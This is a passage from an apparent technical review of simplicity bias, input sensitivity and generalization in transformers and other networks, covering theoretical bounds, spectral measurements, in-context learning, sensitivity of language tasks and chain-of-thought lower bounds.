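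"Unlearnable" is also a strong word for a function computed only by a measure-zero set of weights. Kövér and colleagues argue from Bayes' rule that a function with prior probability 0 has posterior probability 0, whatever the training data. That holds for random sampling but not necessarily for training. A network also usually needs to work only up to some maximum input length. At a single length, the weights that compute FIRST can have a positive volume, and the theorem doesn't estimate that volume. The result is therefore better evidence about whether a transformer can extend a rule to ever longer inputs than about which rule it will learn from inputs of a given length.

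### A guarantee for functions of low degree

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive an upper limit on the error for certain functions of low Fourier degree. This helps show that transformers can learn insensitive functions well, which doesn't follow from the fragility of sensitive ones. The limit depends on the degree $D$ and on the Fourier sparsity $\omega$, the number of parities with nonzero weight when the function is written as a sum of parities. Fourier sparsity is different from the sparsity of a function that depends on only a few bits. For example, PARITY on $n$ bits has a Fourier sparsity of 1 and a degree of $n$.

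Lintilhac and Shaikh first build a transformer by hand. Its first attention layer computes the fraction of ones among the bits in each parity, a small feedforward network converts each fraction into "odd" or "even", and a second attention layer adds up the results. As the number of ones increases, the feedforward network's output has to alternate between two values. A parity with more bits requires more alternations over the same range, so the network's slopes are steeper and small changes to its weights have a larger effect. They prove that the transformer's sharpness, measured by the curvature of the loss, grows at most in proportion to $\omega D^3$. Raising the degree $D$ from 2 to 20 makes this limit 1,000 times as large.

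The next step uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a network on new examples when its weights contain random noise. Leaving out constants and a term for the level of confidence, the bound is

$$\text{error}\lesssim\sigma^2\big(\omega D^3+P\big)+\frac{\Sigma}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\frac{D^3+\omega D\log^2n}{\sigma^2}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $\Sigma$ describes how much the loss varies between inputs, and $P$ allows for changes in sharpness when noise moves the weights. More noise raises the first term but lowers the second, so one chooses the $\sigma$ that minimises the total.

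To draw conclusions about trained transformers from the hand-built one, Lintilhac and Shaikh assume an idealized low-sharpness learner, which fits all the training data and finds weights no larger and no sharper than those of the hand-built transformer. They acknowledge that penalising large weights and sharpness during training does not guarantee this, because a learner could reduce one while increasing the other. In their experiments, trained networks had smaller weights and lower sharpness than the hand-built transformer, each by a factor of about 100. The experiments went up to degree 5, the highest at which training succeeded, and measured sharpness without the noise that the assumption includes.

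For functions with degree 2, a Fourier sparsity of 10 and inputs of 20 bits, the bound becomes informative with 8,192 training examples if one estimates $P$ from measurements on the hand-built transformer. Using only the proven limit on $P$ requires about 2 billion examples, roughly 1,900 times the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

The smaller figure is also optimistic, because Lintilhac and Shaikh measured values of $\Sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.1 and used 0.01. At 0.1, the same bound would require 100 times as many examples, or about 819,000, which is most of the possible strings. The measured gap between training and test error rose faster than linearly with degree, and more steeply for functions with more parities. These results support the form of the bound more than its numerical values.

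The bound also leaves out some functions that transformers learn easily. It applies only to functions whose parities are no more numerous than the input bits and all have the same degree and positive weights. MAJORITY on 11 bits contains 1,024 parities of various degrees, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

### PARITY in one step or many

The bound does apply to PARITY, and Lintilhac and Shaikh use it to compare two ways a transformer can compute the function. The transformer can give the answer in one pass, or it can write out a chain of thought that gives the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so it has degree 2 instead of $n$, which also keeps its sensitivity low.

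With a chain of thought, the bound on the error grows linearly with length, because each of the $n$ steps adds another chance of a mistake. In a single pass, the degree appears in the exponent of the bound, so the bound grows exponentially. The linear result relies on treating some other length-dependent terms in the exponent as constant, so the difference is less sharp than these growth rates suggest.

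Both results are upper limits on the error. A limit that grows exponentially can't guarantee success on long strings, but it doesn't prove that a transformer will fail. Hahn and Rofin found the same contrast in experiments. When they trained a transformer to write out the intermediate parities, its sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits, whereas in single-pass networks it rose steadily between 4 and 30 bits.

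## Measurements on practical image and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from bit strings, where researchers can list the inputs or sample them evenly, but they can't do this with practical models. Even a small CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), far too many for a full Fourier transform. Measurements on practical models therefore cover only a small part of the function, and the results depend on which part is measured.

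### Frequency along lines between photographs

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured the frequency of image classifiers in two ways. One was to mix a wave into the training labels, as Rahaman and colleagues had done for handwritten digits. The wave depends on the overall size $\|X\|$ of an image's pixel values:

$$S(X)=\alpha\big(1+\sin(2\pi f(\|X\|-\text{average}))\big).$$

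The altered label takes a share $S(X)$ of the probability away from the correct class and spreads it equally over all ten classes. Comparing a network's error on new images under the original and altered labels shows how readily it fits a wave of frequency $f$. The networks fitted the lowest-frequency waves almost immediately but did not fit the highest-frequency ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily.

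This method requires training a new network for every frequency, while the other works on a network that is already trained. It blends one test image into another in small steps, usually 50 to 100, and records the predicted class probabilities at each step. These probabilities form a curve, which has a one-dimensional Fourier transform. The score is the share of the curve's strength above a fixed frequency. On CIFAR-10, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues averaged this score over 2,000 pairs of images from the same class and 9,000 pairs from different classes.

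Among six convolutional networks with accuracies from 89.4% to 95.8%, the more accurate ones had higher frequencies on paths between classes and lower frequencies on paths within a class. Improving a network by training it for longer, giving it more images or adding altered copies of the images had the same effect. So during training, frequency rises between classes and falls within them, whereas for a sum of sine waves it simply rises.

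Accuracy itself probably explains part of this pattern. At 89.4% accuracy, about 20% of same-class pairs contain at least one image that the network misclassifies, compared with about 8% at 95.8%. On most paths between those pairs, the prediction has to change somewhere, which adds high frequencies. Using only correctly classified images would remove this effect.

On ImageNet, the researchers studied ten pretrained models, including vision transformers, with accuracies from 64.3% to 81.7%. The gap between the two kinds of path widened during training in all ten. Within classes, however, frequency fell in the ResNets and rose in the CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. ResNet-50 had higher frequencies within classes whose images vary a lot, which suggests that how smooth a good classifier can be depends on its classes.

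Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call the path score a coarse measure and note that a blend of two photographs may not look like a natural image. The score also doesn't distinguish an intended rule from a shortcut. A network that recognised ships by the water around them could be just as smooth within the class, and change just as sharply at the class boundary, as one that recognised the ships themselves.

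### Number sequences with short programs

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested language models on number sequences generated from small arithmetic expressions. The expressions use addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position $i$ in the sequence. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. Because the researchers could list all the small expressions, they knew the shortest one for each sequence and did not need a compressor to estimate its description length. These expressions are much less powerful than a full programming language, so a sequence that needs a long expression may still have a short program.

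They then summed the log-probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to 30 digits of each sequence. The probability fell roughly exponentially with the length of the shortest expression, fairly close to the $2^{-K}$ of Solomonoff induction. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to simple sequences than the much smaller versions did.

GPT-3 was trained on text in which even numbers and squares are presumably more common than the values of arbitrary formulas. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the architecture and the training data. To separate the two, Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models with random weights. They had the models generate sequences using only two distinct tokens and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0, 1, 0, 1, … has complexity 2. Among sequences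 of length 10, the models generated simple ones more often.

At length 100, uniformly random sequences have an average complexity of 98.36. The averages for GPT-2, over 100,000 sequences per model, were:

| Size of GPT-2 | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The difference between random weights and uniform sampling is tiny, although with so many samples it is statistically beyond doubt. A difference this small would arise if one sequence in 270 repeated a single token throughout and the rest were uniformly random. Training lowered the average complexity by 38% to 53%. By this measure, nearly all of the trained models' preference for simple sequences comes from training on text, although the paper puts more emphasis on random and trained models having the same bias.

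However, a simple sequence can score high on this measure. A 0 followed by ninety-nine 1s scores 100, the maximum, because no shorter block reproduces it. Teney and colleagues' Lempel-Ziv scores for random GPT-2 models are therefore not directly comparable with these scores.

Goldblum and colleagues also address a question that the experiments on Boolean functions left open, whether real tasks have short descriptions at all. A trained classifier $p$ can compress the labels $Y$ of a dataset for anyone who already has the inputs $X$. The labels cost about $-\sum_i\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$ bits, and the classifier itself must be added:

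$$K(Y\mid X)\lesssim-\sum_i\log_2p(y_i\mid x_i)+K(p).$$

This gave large savings on CIFAR-10 and on most of the tables of data they tried, even after counting the compressed weights and about 2.5 kilobytes of code. Random labels would almost never compress this much. The researchers also arranged the columns of such tables as pixels and trained a small convolutional network on them. It predicted well, even though the resulting images had no spatial structure.

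This is good evidence that many real labellings are far simpler than random ones, but it is no evidence that the simplest rule that fits them is the intended one. A shortcut that fits the labels equally well also compresses them, and it compresses them better if its description is shorter.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

Training on text has a large effect, so it matters what a model learns from the text first. According to the *distributional* simplicity bias, networks learn the simple statistics of their data before the complex ones. In images, they first learn the average value of each pixel, then how pairs of pixels vary together, then relationships among more pixels. In text, they first learn the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of longer combinations. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) prove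 that once tokens are coded as vectors, these frequencies correspond exactly to the kinds of averages and correlations described for images.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The researchers counted single tokens and pairs in Pythia's training text and generated artificial text with the same frequencies but no other structure. They then measured how well each saved copy predicted it:

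1. Prediction error fell steeply at first. It reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for text based on single tokens than for text based on pairs.
2. It then rose until about step 1,024. This fits a model that has begun to rely on longer patterns, which the artificial text lacks.
3. Later it fell again, and in the smallest models it eventually rose once more.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the later fall to in-context learning, in which the model infers the kind of text from the earlier part of the sequence. Their evidence is that the fall and in-context learning appeared at about the same time in the 12-billion-parameter model.

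In the image experiments, the researchers edited CIFAR-10 images so that the averages and correlations of one class matched those of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the new class, where chance is 10%. By the end of training, the share was often below chance. The early rule, which relies on these simple statistics, is a shortcut if the trainer wants the network to recognise objects. Further training on ordinary images was enough to make the networks largely abandon it, whereas the early rule survives in the linear model of Nakkiran and colleagues.

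Counting soon becomes impossible for longer combinations, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has $10^{12}$ possible triples. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, avoided this problem by building a simplified transformer in which $n$ layers can capture interactions among at most $2^{n-1}+1$ tokens. An interaction among three tokens is an effect that no combination of pairwise effects can reproduce, much as no sum of smaller parities can reproduce the parity of three bits. They trained versions with two, four and six layers on a collection of simple stories, then used them to generate "clones" of the stories with interactions among up to 3, 9 and 33 tokens. The simplest clone contains phrases such as "He was very hungry lion the with".

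Next, they trained a standard four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories and tested it on the clones:

| Largest interaction in the clone | When the error stopped improving much |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens | After about 10,000 steps |
| 9 tokens | After about 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | Still improving at the end, after about 100,000 steps |

A small GPT-style model that predicts the next token showed the same order, as did the four-layer model when trained on Wikipedia articles. The clones are imperfect because the sampling method starts from real stories and may leave traces of them. The models are also tiny by current standards, but Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters showed a similar pattern for pairs of tokens.

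It is less clear whether simplicity causes this order. *Position* (2026) cautions that neither distributional simplicity bias nor spectral bias is a straightforward generalisation of the other, because the first concerns statistics of the data and the second concerns the frequencies of the learned function. It also raises the possibility that networks learn the most common patterns first, and that these happen to be the simple ones in natural data. Rahaman and colleagues had ruled out a similar explanation for sine waves, but the text experiments have no comparable control. Rende and colleagues did train their simplified transformer on artificial sequences generated only from four-token interactions, and it still learned the best approximation based on pairs of tokens first, then the best based on triples. But even in that case, fitting the pairs may have been the quickest way to reduce the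 error.

### Rules inferred from a prompt

In-context learning offers another place to look for a simplicity bias, because the model picks up a rule from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, argue that ordinary training on next-token prediction encourages such a bias. Suppose that a model predicts each of $N$ examples $d_1,\dots,d_N$ from those before it. The number of bits needed to encode all of them is

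$$L=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}-\log_2p_i(d_{i+1}),$$

where $p_i$ is the model's prediction after $i$ examples. If the labels are single bits, a model that guesses at even odds for five examples and then knows the rule needs 5 bits, while one that takes 50 examples to find the rule needs 50. The training loss is exactly this sum, added up over many tasks. Training therefore rewards models that find rules from few examples, and these tend to be rules with short descriptions.

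Researchers trained small transformers with next-token prediction on families of artificial tasks, such as fitting a line or a sum of sine waves. For comparison, they trained the same architecture to reproduce labels it had already seen in the prompt. With few examples, the network trained on next-token prediction did better on new examples. It also chose simpler polynomials when both networks had to express their rule as a polynomial. With many examples, the difference disappeared.

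The argument concerns the goal of training and doesn't guarantee success on unfamiliar tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the code-breaking game Mastermind and a series of guesses with their scores, then asked for the score of a new guess. The secret code had eight digits from 1 to 6, so anyone who knows the game can describe the rule in about 21 bits. GPT-4 didn't find the rule despite its short description. It did worse than a small transformer trained on the game, and even worse than a baseline that used only the frequencies of the scores in the prompt.

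Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, studied prompts that fit both a simple and a complex rule. They trained transformers on some random sequences in which each symbol depended only on the one before it, and others in which it depended on the previous three. A three-symbol rule can reproduce any one-symbol rule exactly, so the simpler sequences fit both kinds of rule. Given a new sequence of the simpler kind, the transformers based their predictions on the last symbol alone.

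Bayes' rule explains the transformers' preference for the simpler kind of process. A process that could use three symbols will rarely ignore two of them by chance, so a sequence in which only the last symbol matters is strong evidence for the simpler kind. Half of the training sequences were also of that kind. The preference was therefore the correct inference from the training data and need not reflect any bias of the architecture.

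The same paper tested GPT-4 on bit strings whose labels fitted both FIRST and the majority vote of the second, fourth and fifth bits. GPT-4 consistently followed FIRST. As in the comparison with MAJORITY on 11 bits, FIRST is simpler by every measure on which the two rules differ, so we can't tell from this result which kind of simplicity mattered. If the prompt's writer had intended the majority vote, GPT-4 would have learned a shortcut.

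### Obstacles to measuring current models

GPT-4, from 2023, is the newest large model in these studies, and the tests on it used only prompts. Most of the other methods need more access than the developers of leading models give. Drawing random weights requires the exact architecture, following the order of learning requires checkpoints saved during training, and comparing that order with the statistics of the training text requires the text itself. Pythia provides all of these, but other models with downloadable weights often come without the training data or the checkpoints.

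Even with full access to a model, researchers would still have to decide which inputs to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, nearly all of them gibberish. Researchers would learn little about how the model treats real questions by averaging sensitivity over all of these prompts, while an average over real questions depends on who collects them. They would also have to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same output. Until researchers agree on such choices, sensitivity and complexity scores for language models are hard to compare across studies.

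## Input sensitivity and the difficulty of reasoning tasks

Researchers who study language models use "sensitivity" to mean either how easily a change to a task's input changes the correct answer, or how much a model's answer changes when an irrelevant detail does. For example, a model that computes PARITY perfectly is as sensitive to its input bits as any function can be, but its answer should not change if someone swaps the order of "odd" and "even" in the question. Both quantities tend to be higher on tasks where models do badly, but for different reasons.

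### Sensitivity of the correct answer

In text, random replacement words are a poor substitute for bit flips, and changing one word often can't reverse the meaning of a whole phrase. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, deal with both problems by replacing groups of words with alternatives that are likely in that context. For a text $x$, a group of words $P$ and the correct label $f$, they define

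$$s(f,x,P)=\text{Var}\big(f(X)\mid X\text{ agrees with }x\text{ outside }P\big).$$

Labels run from −1 to 1, so the variance is 1 if half of the likely replacements reverse the label and 0 if none does. Block sensitivity adds up these variances, using whichever division of the text into separate groups gives the largest total:

$$bs(f,x)=\max_{P_1,\dots,P_k}\sum_{i}s(f,x,P_i).$$

On random bits, PARITY scores $n$ and FIRST scores 1, as they do under ordinary sensitivity.

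One example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" from a film review. If one adjective is missing, the likely replacements are other compliments, so the label stays positive. The phrase's block sensitivity is 0.93 because only one group of words could reverse the label if replaced. The phrase "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88 because three separate changes, such as replacing "funny" with "bleak", could each make it negative.

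Simple classifiers can't compute functions of high block sensitivity unless their weights are large. Suppose a classifier maps every stretch of $k$ neighbouring words to a vector of norm at most $C$, averages these vectors over the text, and applies a function with slope at most $L$. Hahn and colleagues prove that its block sensitivity is at most $2L^2C^2k^2$, however long the text is. Each word contributes less to the average in a longer text, so adding words doesn't allow more groups of words to have a large effect.

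To estimate the sensitivity of real tasks, the researchers used two pretrained models, XLNet to generate ten replacements for each group of words and RoBERTa to label the results. A text has too many groups to try them all, so they tested only stretches of up to eight tokens and combinations of larger segments, which underestimates sensitivity. On 20 short reviews for which they could try every group, this restriction lowered the average sensitivity estimate from 1.59 to 1.35 but hardly changed the ranking of the reviews.

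Hahn and colleagues applied the method to 15 language tasks. Sentiment and topic-like classification tasks had low sensitivity, mostly below 3 per text. Three tasks that require some reasoning had the highest averages: deciding whether one text implies another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and what a pronoun refers to (WSC). They then compared each task's average sensitivity with how much three kinds of model improved on always guessing the most common label. The correlation was −0.71 for a classifier that averages word vectors, −0.82 for an LSTM without pretraining, and −0.05 for RoBERTa.

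The first two correlations are strong, but they come from a small number of tasks that also differ in length, amount of training data and whether they involve comparing two texts. Hahn and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa shows no correlation because pretraining produces representations from which a low-sensitivity classifier can get the answer. That may be right, but their method could hardly have found a correlation, because RoBERTa supplied the labels and they therefore needed tasks on which it already did well. It approached or exceeded human performance on all the tasks from GLUE, the harder of their collections. Sensitivity might still predict failure on tasks that are hard for RoBERTa.

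Comparing inputs within a single task avoids many of these differences. Among film reviews, all three models made more errors on the more sensitive ones, while sentence length had no significant effect. The coefficient for sensitivity was about as large for RoBERTa (−1.37) as for the word-vector classifier (−1.22) and the LSTM (−1.16), although RoBERTa was more accurate on sensitive reviews overall. So pretraining did not remove the link between sensitivity and errors. Sensitive reviews tended to mix positive and negative phrases. Such reviews can be ambiguous, so block sensitivity may partly measure how debatable the label is.

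The researchers also trained LSTMs on artificial functions of up to 15 bits with chosen levels of average sensitivity. The networks fitted functions of low sensitivity perfectly, but after 100,000 training steps they did little better than chance on the most sensitive ones. High sensitivity doesn't guarantee difficulty, however, even for a single architecture. In experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, LSTMs easily learned PARITY on 40 bits. The artificial functions were random mixtures of parities, which, unlike PARITY, can't be computed by just flipping one stored bit at each 1.

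### Checking the estimates against people

Because RoBERTa provides the labels, the estimates could mix the model's sensitivity with the task's. If RoBERTa changed its answer when a changed word did not affect the correct label, the task would look more sensitive than it is. Hahn and colleagues checked this by asking people to label the altered versions of 60 film reviews and 30 items from RTE. Participants rejected 11% to 18% of the altered texts as meaningless, and RoBERTa agreed with the most common human label 72% of the time on RTE and 80% to 85% of the time on reviews.

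Sensitivity estimates based on human labels correlated closely with those based on RoBERTa's labels (0.85 for reviews and 0.91 for RTE). The human-based estimates for RTE were somewhat lower, as expected if some of the measured sensitivity came from RoBERTa's instability, but RTE remained clearly more sensitive than the reviews.

In another check, 30 people rewrote texts to reverse the label, and earned a bonus for each further rewrite that changed different words. They found more rewrites for RTE than for reviews, even though they could change only one of RTE's two texts. The difference between the tasks is therefore not an artefact of RoBERTa.

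A weak model distorts the estimate in the other direction. When Hahn and colleagues used an LSTM that performed at chance on RTE, the estimated sensitivity was low for nearly every input, at about 0.5. The method can therefore measure a task's sensitivity only if some model can already do the task.

### Answers that change when they should not

Multiple-choice questions offer a simple way to measure the instability of a model, because the order of the options has no bearing on which of them is correct. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, asked six language models each question twice. In one test they reversed the labels A, B, C and D, in another they listed the options in reverse order with their labels attached, and in a third they reversed the options under fixed labels. The fluctuation rate is the share of questions for which the model's choice changed. These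 are the results of the third test on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects:

| Model | Average accuracy | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 64.4% | 36.3% |
| PaLM 2 | 63.5% | 32.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 28.8% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | 47.3% | 42.6% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion parameters | 36.8% | 54.7% |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 31.4% | 74.5% |

All six models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. When Wei and colleagues compared the 57 subjects, the four most accurate models changed their answers more often in subjects where they were less accurate. The trend was much weaker for the two smaller LLaMA models. The researchers suggest that models are more confident on easy questions and so less likely to change their answers.

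Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. If a model gives two different answers to a question, at least one of them is wrong, so with an average accuracy of $a$ the fluctuation rate can't exceed $2(1-a)$. At 90% accuracy it is at most 20%, while at 60% it can be as high as 80%. A model that guesses at random among four options changes its answer 75% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate of the smallest LLaMA model. That LLaMA model is near chance in most subjects, so there is little variation in its accuracy for the fluctuation rate to correlate with.

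This measure also misses instability that doesn't change the answer. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) measured changes in a model's confidence on physics problems. They built families of four prompts that differ only in one irrelevant detail. In one family, the task is to find an object's kinetic energy, and the prompts also mention the laboratory's floor area, which varies from 10 to 80 square metres. A computer algebra program verified for each family that the correct answer has zero sensitivity to the detail, so any change in confidence comes from the model.

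Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if the probability of the correct answer falls by a factor of at least 1.65 (0.5 in natural logarithms) between the first prompt and any of the others. In the floor-area family it fell by a factor of 2.8, although Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered all four prompts correctly. Of 140 families, 50.0% were sensitive for Qwen and 22.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. Only 25 families were sensitive for both, so the researchers conclude that sensitivity depends on the combination of model and problem. But if sensitivity in the two models were unrelated, about 16 of Llama's 32 sensitive families would also be sensitive for Qwen. The overlap of 25 suggests that some problems tend to produce sensitivity in both models.

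The largest effects of irrelevant quantities occurred when a distracting number was close to the answer. In one family, where the correct answer was 6.928, mentioning a torque of 6.9 newton-metres in an unrelated system reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of more than 20,000. But across all families with distractors in the same units as the answer, closeness hardly correlated with the size of the effect (0.07).

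Instability and difficulty overlapped here too, as families for which Qwen's internal activity predicted errors were more often sensitive. But the two seem at least partly separable. When Mishra and colleagues disabled four attention heads in one layer of Qwen, the distracting numbers no longer lowered its confidence on 20 strongly affected families, while its accuracy on 40 other families barely changed (from 70.0% to 71.3%). If instability were the main reason Qwen fails at physics problems, one might expect removing it to raise accuracy more, though the accuracy test did not use the 20 affected families.

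A general bias towards low sensitivity does not prevent this kind of error, because it limits how strongly the output responds to the input as a whole, regardless of which changes matter. A model with this bias can still respond too little to a relevant quantity, such as the mass of an object, and too much to an irrelevant one, such as the area of the floor.

### Finding the right arm of a star

A correlation between sensitivity and difficulty doesn't show that sensitivity causes the difficulty. The path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024, allows a more direct test because researchers can change the training data while keeping the task the same. In the task's graph, several arms radiate from a central node. The model receives the edges in random order, together with the centre and the last node of one arm, and has to write out that arm from the centre outwards. Only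 the first step requires a choice, so with two arms, a model that guesses is right half of the time. Ordinary language models did no better.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed a shortcut created by teacher forcing, the standard training method in which the model sees the correct previous nodes before it predicts the next one. The model can then predict every node after the first step by looking up a single edge, so only the label for the first step trains it to trace the whole arm. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained models to predict only the first step, where the edge look-up is of no use, and the models still failed. The shortcut therefore at most uses up training labels that could have helped, rather than blocking learning directly. It remains unclear why the first-step label alone is not enough.

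Frydenlund conjectured that the task is hard because the answer is sensitive to a single token, the target node. Changing the target changes the correct first step even if the graph stays the same. With two arms of five nodes each (counting the shared centre) and 100 possible node names, there are about $1.4\times10^{18}$ combinations of graph and target, so an ordinary training set of 2 million random examples almost never contains the same graph with both targets. Many accidental patterns in the graphs can then fit the labels, and the models did overfit.

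Frydenlund therefore added structured samples, which pair the same graph with a different target in the same training batch. The table gives the share of 11 training runs (per setting) in which an encoder learned the task:

| | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With structured samples | 100% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Model with more layers, ordinary samples | 100% | 55% | 73% | 18% |
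| Model with more layers, structured samples | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

Structured samples and extra layers both helped a lot, but neither was enough for GPT-style decoders. Structured samples reduced overfitting in the decoders, but no decoder learned the task when the edges were in random order. The samples don't change the task's sensitivity. They only reveal which token matters, so their success shows that identifying the relevant input was part of the problem.

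Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several ways to train decoders on small path-star graphs. These included hiding some of the previous nodes during training, mixing arms of different lengths, and having the model predict several later nodes at once. All of these methods also train the model on shorter versions of the same search.

One experiment tested the sensitivity conjecture. If the difficulty comes from depending on a single token, naming several nodes of the correct arm during training should help. This did help, but naming a single random node from the arm helped more. That version also depends on one token, as the original does, but the random node is often nearer to the centre, which makes the search shorter. Frydenlund concludes that breaking the task into smaller parts explains the improvement better than reduced sensitivity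 does. He leaves the conjecture open because naming several nodes may also have added noise. All these methods became less successful as the graphs grew.

When the model had to write the arm in reverse, starting from the target, every training run succeeded. In this order, each step requires only one edge look-up from a node already in the context. The graph and the question are the same as before, so the difficulty depends on how much of the search the model has to complete before it writes anything.

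### Why written steps help

The chain of running parities that makes PARITY easier for transformers shows how writing down intermediate results lowers sensitivity. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the input bits and let $t_i$ be the parity of the first $i$ of them. Then

$$t_i=t_{i-1}\oplus x_i,\qquad t_0=0,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. For the string 10110, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the last of these is the answer. Each update depends on only two bits, so its sensitivity is 2 whatever the length. A model that answers at once has to compute a function of sensitivity 300 for a string of 300 bits, while a model that writes out the steps computes a function of sensitivity 2 three hundred times.

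The procedure as a whole still computes PARITY, so flipping the first bit must change the answer. It does so by changing $t_1$, which changes $t_2$, and so on. But the network computes each of these values in a separate pass, with the previous result as part of its input, so no single pass has to combine all $n$ bits.

Hahn and Rofin prove a more general version for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read one symbol at a time. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol. If a transformer writes out each state, the sensitivity of every step stays below a constant that doesn't depend on input length. With eight states and the symbols 0 and 1, for example, three bits can record the state and one the symbol, so at most four bits can affect the next state. With sensitivity bounded this way, their theorem about sharp minima no longer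 implies that the network must be fragile.

This removes one obstacle but doesn't guarantee that training will succeed or that a long chain will be correct. Low sensitivity makes each step easier, but longer inputs need more steps, which gives more chances for error. If each update of the running parity has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the final answer after 300 steps is right about 77% of the time. All 300 updates are correct only about 74% of the time, but the answer is also right when an even number of mistakes cancel out.

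### How many steps are necessary

Written steps take time and computing power, so it matters whether a short chain of thought could do the same work as a long one. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove minimum lengths for four tasks. They study an idealised transformer in which each attention head looks only at the position with the highest score, and the bounds apply to the worst input of each size. Constant factors are left out here:

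| Task | Minimum length | Length of a known chain |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY of $N$ bits | $N$ | $N$ |
| Middle digit of the product of two $N$-bit numbers | $N$ | $N\log N$, for the whole product |
| Median of $N$ numbers | $N$ | $N$ |
| Whether a path connects two of $V$ nodes in a graph with $E$ edges | $E\log V$ | $E\log V$ |

The proof shows that a short chain can't take enough of the input into account. It runs roughly as follows:

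1. Fix a small fraction of the input bits in such a way that they attract the attention heads. Every internal value then depends on at most a constant number $c$ of the remaining bits.
2. Each symbol in the chain of thought now also depends on only a limited number of bits, and fixing those bits fixes the symbol.
3. If the chain is much shorter than the input, one can fix all its symbols, and therefore the final answer, while most of the input bits are still free.

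For PARITY this is impossible, because any free bit can still change the answer. The length of the chain therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the input. The argument is not trivial, because a head can depend on every bit even though it attends to only one position. For example, a single head can check whether a string contains a 0 by attending to a 0 if there is one.

The minimum lengths depend on the idealisation of hard attention, so they don't automatically apply to practical models. Fixing a small fraction of the bits can't determine the value of MAJORITY either, so the same argument implies that a hard-attention transformer needs a long chain of thought for it. Ordinary transformers learn MAJORITY without any written steps, because their attention can average over all positions. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn to solve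 any of their four tasks with a much shorter chain.

Their experiments suggest that shortening the chain is difficult in practice too. They trained ordinary transformers on PARITY for up to 500 bits but kept only every $k$-th running parity, so that each step depended on $k+1$ bits. Training worked up to about $k=3$, so the networks could learn steps that were somewhat more sensitive, but not much more so.

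Another experiment replaced the running parities with a row of dots, which gives the network extra positions for computation but no intermediate results to read back. The dots helped much less, even when there were more dots than input bits. For hard-attention transformers, Amiri and colleagues prove that the number of dots needed to compute parity grows faster than any power of the input length. These results support the sensitivity explanation over the simpler idea that a chain of thought helps only by providing more computation.

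Multiplication gives further evidence, because the digits of a single product differ in sensitivity. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, whereas the middle digits depend on many digits of both factors. When Amiri and colleagues trained a transformer to multiply 12-digit numbers without written steps, it predicted the digits at both ends exactly but made many errors in the middle. All the digits belong to the same problems and come from the same network, so differences between datasets can't explain the pattern. But the middle digits also take more arithmetic operations to compute, so this comparison can't separate the effect of sensitivity from that of the number of operations.

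### Low sensitivity, hard search

Sparse parities show most clearly that low sensitivity doesn't make a task easy. The parity of four particular bits has a sensitivity of 4 at every input length, and if one divides by the length, its sensitivity falls as the input grows. But a learner that doesn't know which four bits matter has ever more possibilities to consider:

| Input length | Sensitivity | Divided by length | Possible sets of four bits |
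|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0.1 | 91,390 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.04 | 3.9 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.004 | 41 billion |

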